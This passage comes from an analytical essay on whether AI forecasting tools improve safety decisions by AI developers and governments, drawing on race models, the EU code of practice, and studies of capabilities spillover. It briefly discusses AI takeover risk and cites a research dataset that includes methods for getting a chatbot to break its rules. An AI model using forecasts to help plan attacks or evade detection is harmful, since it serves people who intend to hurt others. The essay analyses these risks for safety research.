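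Joint forecasts would make it harder for one company to give a convenient date. The code permits but doesn't require them, and CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) does not list them among the topics of the signatories' July 17 meeting with the AI Office. Participants did discuss "marginal-risk" clauses, which apply when a company considers advancing its models' capabilities because a competitor has deployed a potentially unsafe system. The AI Office wants companies to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. The situation they cover is close to Hendrycks's example of a developer that deploys hastily because it wrongly believes a rival is ahead. A company that invoked such a clause could be asked to state its estimate of the rival's capabilities and let an outside forecaster make another.

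The code also lists forecasts of general trends, such as computing use and the efficiency of algorithms, among the methods companies can use to study a risk. It doesn't specify whether people or machines should make these forecasts, so an automated forecaster would probably be acceptable if the company could justify its estimates.

### Where automated forecasts come in

Nearly all of Rosenberg's cases involve human forecasters. The exception is ForecastBench, which he says interested senior American security officials because it showed that AI could soon catch up with the best human forecasters. Their interest was in how well machines forecast, and Rosenberg doesn't say that any official acted on a machine's forecast of an event.

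Risk modeling is one way AI's own estimates could enter decisions directly. Participants in a workshop described by Jackson and colleagues were uneasy about using language models as simulated experts, because few studies have tested them, but were keen to find out whether the models could replace human experts. In earlier work on cyberattacks, the models' estimates were consistent with each other and changed in plausible directions. Nobody could check whether the estimates were well calibrated, and human estimates are an uncertain standard for comparison because groups of experts disagree on the same questions. The workshop report recommends putting simulated experts through the same procedures as human ones. In the Delphi method, for example, experts give estimates separately, see the others' answers and reasons, and then revise their own.

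Rosenberg expects AI to make good forecasts more than a hundred times cheaper, and says decision-makers particularly want to be able to add confidential documents. An AI could also make thousands of conditional forecasts, which people would find tedious, to search for the questions on which two camps disagree. The benchmark funder found that kind of result useful. However, automated forecasters are weak at conditional forecasts, which would limit the search, and cheaper forecasts don't help the leaders who ignored accurate ones they had already paid for.

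### What would count as proof

Companies and agencies could easily keep records that could settle much of the dispute. On March 1, for example, a company's release committee writes down that it plans to release a model in May, puts the risk of a serious accident at 2%, and would delay if the risk were above 5%. On March 10 it receives a forecast of 9%, with reasons. On March 15 it postpones the release and names the forecast as the cause. An outsider can read these entries to see what changed and why.

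Without the first entry, the forecasters can claim credit for a delay that the engineers had already asked for, and a critic can dismiss a real success by saying the company would have delayed anyway. Writing down the 5% beforehand also makes it harder for the committee to use the forecast as an excuse. Parry and colleagues have the beginnings of such a record, because they asked the same people for estimates before and after a specific piece of evidence. But the estimates were about an outbreak, and none of those people had to make a decision.

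A complete record would also include the forecasts that did not change a decision. Rosenberg's list contains only successes, as anyone's would. Six changed decisions would be a large share if the institute advised on ten, but a small one if it advised on three hundred.

Confidentiality makes this harder but not impossible. A company could publish the entries a year later, when the model is no longer commercially sensitive, or let an independent reviewer read them and report only how many decisions changed. At present the institute shows its confidential case studies mainly to its funders and asks them to judge the value, but funders have some reason to believe that the work they paid for was worthwhile. Abramovitch offered to sign a confidentiality agreement and said he might change his mind, but a reviewer who had not already taken a public position would be more convincing to both sides.

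Showing that forecasts improve decisions would take many decisions and a comparison group, so even a perfect record of one decision isn't enough. The participant who proposed tracking organizations' spending said they knew of no randomized trial that had measured forecasts' effect in this way, and that they were working on one.

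## Whether the tools help cautious and reckless actors alike

A company that fears an accident and a company that fears only its competitors can buy the same forecasting tool. This hardly matters if nearly everyone with power wants to avoid a catastrophe, because better forecasts will help them do so. But people also use forecasts to judge how much risk they can get away with and how close their rivals are.

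### Errors that nobody wanted to make

Lukas Finnveden makes the optimistic case in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay published by Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI. Finnveden argues that most of the risk of AI takeover, and most of the risk of human extinction, comes from "unforced errors", because the vast majority of powerful people want neither outcome but many underestimate the danger. Finnveden's estimate of the probability of takeover would fall by more than half if people were going to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about it.

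That estimate is a personal judgment, based on the view that the problem is mainly ignorance. A chief executive may think a new system has a 10% chance of ending in disaster and build it anyway, because a rival would otherwise build it first. A more accurate probability wouldn't change that decision unless it was very different from 10%.

Mistakes about the rival look easier to fix. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives an example from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviets were far ahead and could have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959, so the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had four of these missiles, compared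 with its own 40.

A good forecast of Soviet production might have prevented some of that rush. But the United States had built more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, nearly all of them after it knew it was ahead, so fear of falling behind can't have been its only motive.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) shows how strongly people react to a rival. In the experiment, pairs of people played a game about developing AI. Each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

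Players whose risk could reach 90% chose unsafe development about as often as those whose risk stopped at 60%. Players' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. In an analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned in advance, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their rival had done so or when they were behind. The effect of the rival's choice held up in every version of the analysis, while the effect of being behind was less certain.

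If the players understood the rules, they had better information about their own risk than any forecaster could give an AI developer, but that information made little difference. Forecasts of what rivals will do may therefore affect a race more than forecasts of accidents. A company that learns it is ahead can slow down, but one that learns it is behind has a new reason to cut corners.

### When a forecast makes a developer more dangerous

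In the earlier examples, a delay meant a loss of 10 for the developer and could prevent a harm of 200, so its threshold for delaying was a 5% risk. Now suppose a reckless developer bears only 50 of the harm, and the other 150 falls on people it doesn't care about. It delays only when the risk is above 10/50, or 20%.

The table shows what happens when this developer gets a forecaster that correctly sorts its releases into two groups of equal size. Society's loss includes any loss from delay.

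| Average risk | Forecasts | What the developer does | Developer's expected loss | Society's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | None | Releases everything | 7.5 | 30 |
| 15% | 4% or 26% | Delays half | 6 | 9 |
| 25% | None | Delays everything | 10 | 10 |
| 25% | 10% or 40% | Releases half | 7.5 | 15 |

The forecasts help the developer in both cases. At an average risk of 15%, they also help everyone else, because the developer stops releasing the models with a 26% risk. At an average risk of 25%, they hurt everyone else, because the developer had been delaying every model and now releases those with a 10% risk. That risk is low enough for the developer but twice what society would accept.

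The damage comes from forecasts between 5% and 20%, where the developer would release the model but society would prefer that it didn't. A better forecaster might split the same releases into groups with risks of 4% and 46%. The developer would then release only models that society would also release, and society's loss would fall to 9. With a perfect forecaster, it would fall to 2.5. In this example, an extremely accurate forecaster is safe even when a reckless developer uses it, but forecasters of AI accidents are unlikely to be that accurate for a long time.

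The effect of a forecast depends on what the developer would do without one. If it would release nearly everything, it has almost no delays to abandon, so a forecast can only make it more careful. The danger is greater where law or public alarm has already made developers cautious, because they will be looking for a reason to release. Making the developer liable for the whole harm of 200 would remove the conflict, because its threshold would then be 5% and it would delay the models with a 10% risk as well as those with a 40% risk.

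Liability does nothing about people who want to cause harm. A government planning an invasion could ask a forecaster which month its enemy's allies would be least likely to respond, and a terrorist group could ask which attack the police would be least likely to detect. In another essay, Forethought predicts that access to the best AI systems will be unequal, and thinks this will favor abuse. The argument about unforced errors is also weaker here. Few leaders want humanity to die out, but some want a war they expect to win, and an accurate forecast may confirm that expectation.

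### What happens when rivals can see each other

Forecasts of a rival's progress may do harm even if the rival is further behind than people fear. In a well-known model of an AI race, knowing more about everyone's capabilities usually makes a disaster more likely. The model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), has several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and some maximum, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so caution slows it down. The team with the highest score wins. If the winner has chosen a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

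A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it, given what the others are doing.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2. If neither knows anyone's capability, including its own, each has an even chance of winning. A team that cut its safety by 0.1 from full safety would gain about 0.05 by winning more often and lose about 0.05 through disasters, so neither team has a reason to cut safety, and both stay safe.

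If each team knows only its own capability, its best safety level is half that capability. A team with a capability of 1.8 will probably win anyway, so it chooses a safety level of 0.9. A team with a capability of 0.6 will win only by taking risks or facing an even weaker rival, so it chooses 0.3.

If both teams know everything, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.8 and its rival has 1.5. The leader can be sure of staying ahead only with a safety level of 0.3 or lower, because at any higher level the rival could overtake it by being less safe. At 0.3, the leader runs a 70% risk of disaster, compared with 10% when it couldn't see its rival.

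The next table gives the overall chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Enmity | Maximum capability | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Even in this model, knowing a rival's capability doesn't always make teams less safe. In the last row, where capability matters little compared with risk-taking and enmity between the teams is low, teams that know each other's capability are safer than teams that know only their own.

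The result also depends on the highest score always winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, so that a team's chance of winning depends on its lead and on how decisive the race is. A team with a lead of 0.3 wins 57% of the time when decisiveness is 1, and 86% of the time when it is 6. When luck matters a lot, giving up safety improves a team's chance of winning only slightly, so even close rivals are more careful. In the case they plot, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge until decisiveness reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that.

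Nobody knows how decisive the race to build advanced AI is. Better forecasts of rivals should make a company safer if it can usually catch up from six months behind, but they could make companies rush if the first to automate AI research would pull ahead for good. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that races become more dangerous when the loser's safety matters as well as the winner's. This is closer to the situation in AI, where several companies test and release powerful models.

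Both models leave out the kind of mistake that worries Finnveden, because the teams in them know exactly how dangerous their shortcuts are. A leader that accepts a 70% risk of disaster does so knowingly. The models are therefore evidence about forecasts of a rival's capability, but not about forecasts that reveal an unsuspected danger.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model how beliefs about the danger itself affect a race. Two states decide whether to race toward superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities, or to pause. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both states think the harm from losing control would far outweigh the benefit of winning, pausing is in each one's interest. If they think the harm would be much smaller, they race. In between, there are cases where each would pause if it trusted the other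 to pause too.

A forecast that made the catastrophe look worse would encourage a pause, but greater certainty that superintelligence is possible discourages one, because the leading state becomes confident of winning and its rival becomes desperate. A forecast such as "70% by 2030" could have both effects, by making the danger feel real and the prize feel close.

The atomic bomb may be an example of the second effect. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans had good enough estimates to forecast accurately how long the work would take. Spending rose enormously, and the project went ahead with its first test although some physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues think greater certainty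 contributed to this. But the United States had also entered the war by then, so it is hard to say how much the forecasts mattered.

### Whether forecasting research makes AI more powerful

Work on forecasting could also increase risk by making AI systems more capable in general. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) proposes testing for this kind of capabilities externality by measuring how much a method improves performance on its safety goal and how much it improves general abilities. The paper's example is anomaly detection, in which an image model learns to recognize inputs unlike anything it has seen. A method passes if it makes the model better at noticing strange images without making it much better at classifying ordinary ones. If both improve together, the researchers may only have built a better model, which someone else would have done anyway.

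Hendrycks and Mazeika also provide a checklist. Automated forecasting does badly on it:

| Question | Answer for automated forecasting |
|---|---|
| Do researchers already work on this task to make AI more capable? | Hardly in 2022, but xAI and Google DeepMind now have systems on forecasting leaderboards |
| Does the work help with general prediction, reasoning, research or internet use? | Yes |
| Does general ability strongly predict skill at the task? | Not in people, according to Hendrycks, but probably in language models |
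| Does safety improve as a result of greater capability? | Yes |

The answer about language models is an inference from tournament results, in which the leading bot makers mostly used the newest models. In their 2022 post, Hendrycks and a co-author argued that forecasting work was mostly engineering around existing models, so it had little effect on the models. They added that people should discourage the work if it started to improve general capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika say that no single answer on the checklist is decisive, but four unfavorable answers are a good reason to run the actual test.

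Some parts of a forecasting system probably improve a model's other abilities more than others do. A statistical correction that changes a forecast from 60% to 70% does nothing for a model's ability to write code. A dated news archive helps with historical research but not much else. Training a model to reason better about forecasts is more worrying, because the same skills might help it plan or do science. A developer could check by giving the trained and untrained versions the same tests in coding, mathematics and research. If the Brier score falls from 0.20 to 0.15 and the other results stay the same, the training has improved forecasting without improving the other abilities tested.

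There is a good case for tolerating some spillover. AI companies already spend so much on general capabilities that a small forecasting project is unlikely to advance them much. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, argue that a tool can be worth developing faster if it improves the targeted task more than it improves others. When AI is advancing quickly, getting a protective tool a few months earlier could put it in place before the danger it protects against arrives.

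Finnveden hopes to make AI's ability to understand the world improve faster than its ability to build new technology. Inventors usually get quick feedback and can use precise mathematical models, while someone forecasting a political crisis has to combine messy evidence and overcome political bias. Different training methods might therefore help with each. The distinction doesn't hold for forecasts of AI experiment results.

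### Predicting which AI research will work

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, trained a system to predict which of two research ideas would work better. They collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two methods of getting a chatbot to break its rules, and the test results for both. They trained the language model GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs, then tested it on 1,585 others that each included an idea published after the model's knowledge cutoff. The system, which could also search for earlier papers, picked the better idea 77% of the time, while leading models without the training did about as well as chance.

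The comparison with people is less certain. On 45 difficult pairs about language technology, the system was right 64.4% of the time and a majority vote of five experts 48.9%, a difference of only seven pairs, which could be luck. On unpublished ideas, which the model can't have seen, the system was right 63.6% of the time, so 77% may be too optimistic for a laboratory using it on its own new ideas.

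Even the lower figure would be valuable. A laboratory with enough computing power to test only one idea from each of 100 pairs would pick the better one about 50 times by tossing a coin and about 64 times by using the system. Wen and colleagues present their work as a way to accelerate AI research, and suggest using the system to train models that come up with ideas. Safety researchers could use the system too. But if it speeds up all AI research equally, and most of that research aims to make models more powerful, it will probably add more to capabilities than to safety.

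Training GPT-4.1 on past results raised its accuracy from about 51% to 77%, while training it on its own written reasoning didn't help. A safety group that published a large forecasting dataset about AI experiments would therefore give every laboratory the most useful component of a forecasting tool. Publishing a dataset about elections or ceasefires would carry much less risk of helping reckless laboratories.

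Finance creates a different problem, which is that trading firms will pay for general forecasting skill whether or not anyone cares about AI safety, and anyone with enough money will be able to buy some of it. A forecaster slightly better than the market at predicting interest rates can make a lot of money, which is why the investment firm Bridgewater built its system. Trading firms also have a strong reason to keep their best forecasts secret, because forecasts lose their value once everyone has them.

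This weakens the cases both for and against safety researchers working on forecasting, since improving something that traders would soon have improved anyway does little good or harm. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think outsiders may be able to speed up the most profitable AI applications by only weeks or months, and less profitable ones by many months or even years. By that reasoning, safety funders should let banks forecast interest rates and instead fund forecasts that no rich customer is paying for, such as whether a proposed safeguard would prevent accidents.

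### Who should see the forecasts

Publishing the forecasts is one remedy for reckless use. In the example with an average risk of 25%, a regulator who saw the 10% forecast and could block any release with a risk above 5% would stop the developer, and society's loss would return to 10. Publication also helps people without formal power, such as customers, journalists and the developer's staff, who can ask why it is releasing a model with a 10% risk of an accident.

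One objection to public forecasts is that rivals read them too. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) begins with Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that an unreleased model had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The warning helped people protect their systems, but it also showed competitors what Anthropic could build. There is no public evidence that it changed any rival's plans, but rivals do react to such news. OpenAI says it started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in mathematics, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere.

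In Ding's model, a laboratory can prove that it has found a hazard, and a rival then guesses whether the laboratory is ahead. Suppose the rival will speed up only if it thinks the laboratory is at least 50% likely to be ahead, and 60% of laboratories that find a hazard really are ahead. If every laboratory warned, the rival would always speed up. Laboratories that are ahead have the most to lose from this, so more of them keep quiet. In equilibrium, laboratories that are ahead warn two-thirds as often as the others, and the rival speeds up after some warnings but not all.

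Paying laboratories to issue warnings would then produce more warnings, but each one would be more likely to make the rival speed up. Ding finds that if a laboratory warns only to prevent an accident that would also hurt itself, its warnings must reduce the risk on balance, because otherwise it would stay silent. This reasoning doesn't apply to an outside forecaster that publishes to attract attention or customers. Sending the forecast confidentially to the people who can fix the problem reduces the racing, but it also hides the forecast from the public, whose pressure was a reason for publishing.

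Finnveden suggests giving several powerful groups, such as AI companies, governments and opposition parties, access to the tools at about the same time, so that each can check how the others use them. An opposition party could run the government's question through its own forecaster and challenge a minister who claimed a war would be short. Rival states might also find it easier to agree on a pause if they trusted the same forecasts. It would be best to arrange this early, because people are more willing to accept a method before they know it will contradict them.

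Groups with access to the same forecasting tool can still differ in the data and computing power they give it. A company can give its forecaster internal test results and run it a million times, while an opposition party has public news and a small budget. A government can add secret intelligence. The company might also keep a stronger model for itself, and outsiders might not know. Forethought raises the possibility that a small elite will keep very good information for itself and leave everyone else confused. It also leaves open whether a good outcome depends more on improving everyone's understanding or that of the people who already think most clearly. If a few decision-makers matter most, waiting until every group has access could mean that they get forecasts too late to prevent their mistakes.

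Simultaneous access also gives the tools to reckless users. A provider could exclude known terrorists and hostile governments, but it would be harder to exclude a company that operates legally and cares too little about other people. That company may be one of the groups whose mistakes Forethought most wants the tools to prevent.

The remaining option is for researchers to concentrate on safety questions. They could build datasets about accidents, safeguards and the effects of regulation, and avoid questions about which company is ahead or which research idea will work. This should reduce racing and make the tools less helpful to capabilities research. It also suits funders who want to pay for forecasts that the market won't supply.

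Too few serious AI accidents have happened to train a forecasting model on them alone. Developers have to train it on elections, prices and wars as well, and the skill it learns will work on almost any question. A provider can refuse to answer certain questions, but this won't stop someone who has downloaded the model and can remove the restriction. Even the answers to many safety questions are useful to the wrong people. A regulator would want to know whether a safeguard will stop most attempts to misuse a model, and so would someone planning to misuse it.

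A developer that asks about safety may still act unsafely on the answer. The reckless developer asked only about the risk of an accident, and the correct answer of 10% led it to release a model it would otherwise have delayed. A binding commitment not to release at a risk of 5% or more would have prevented this.
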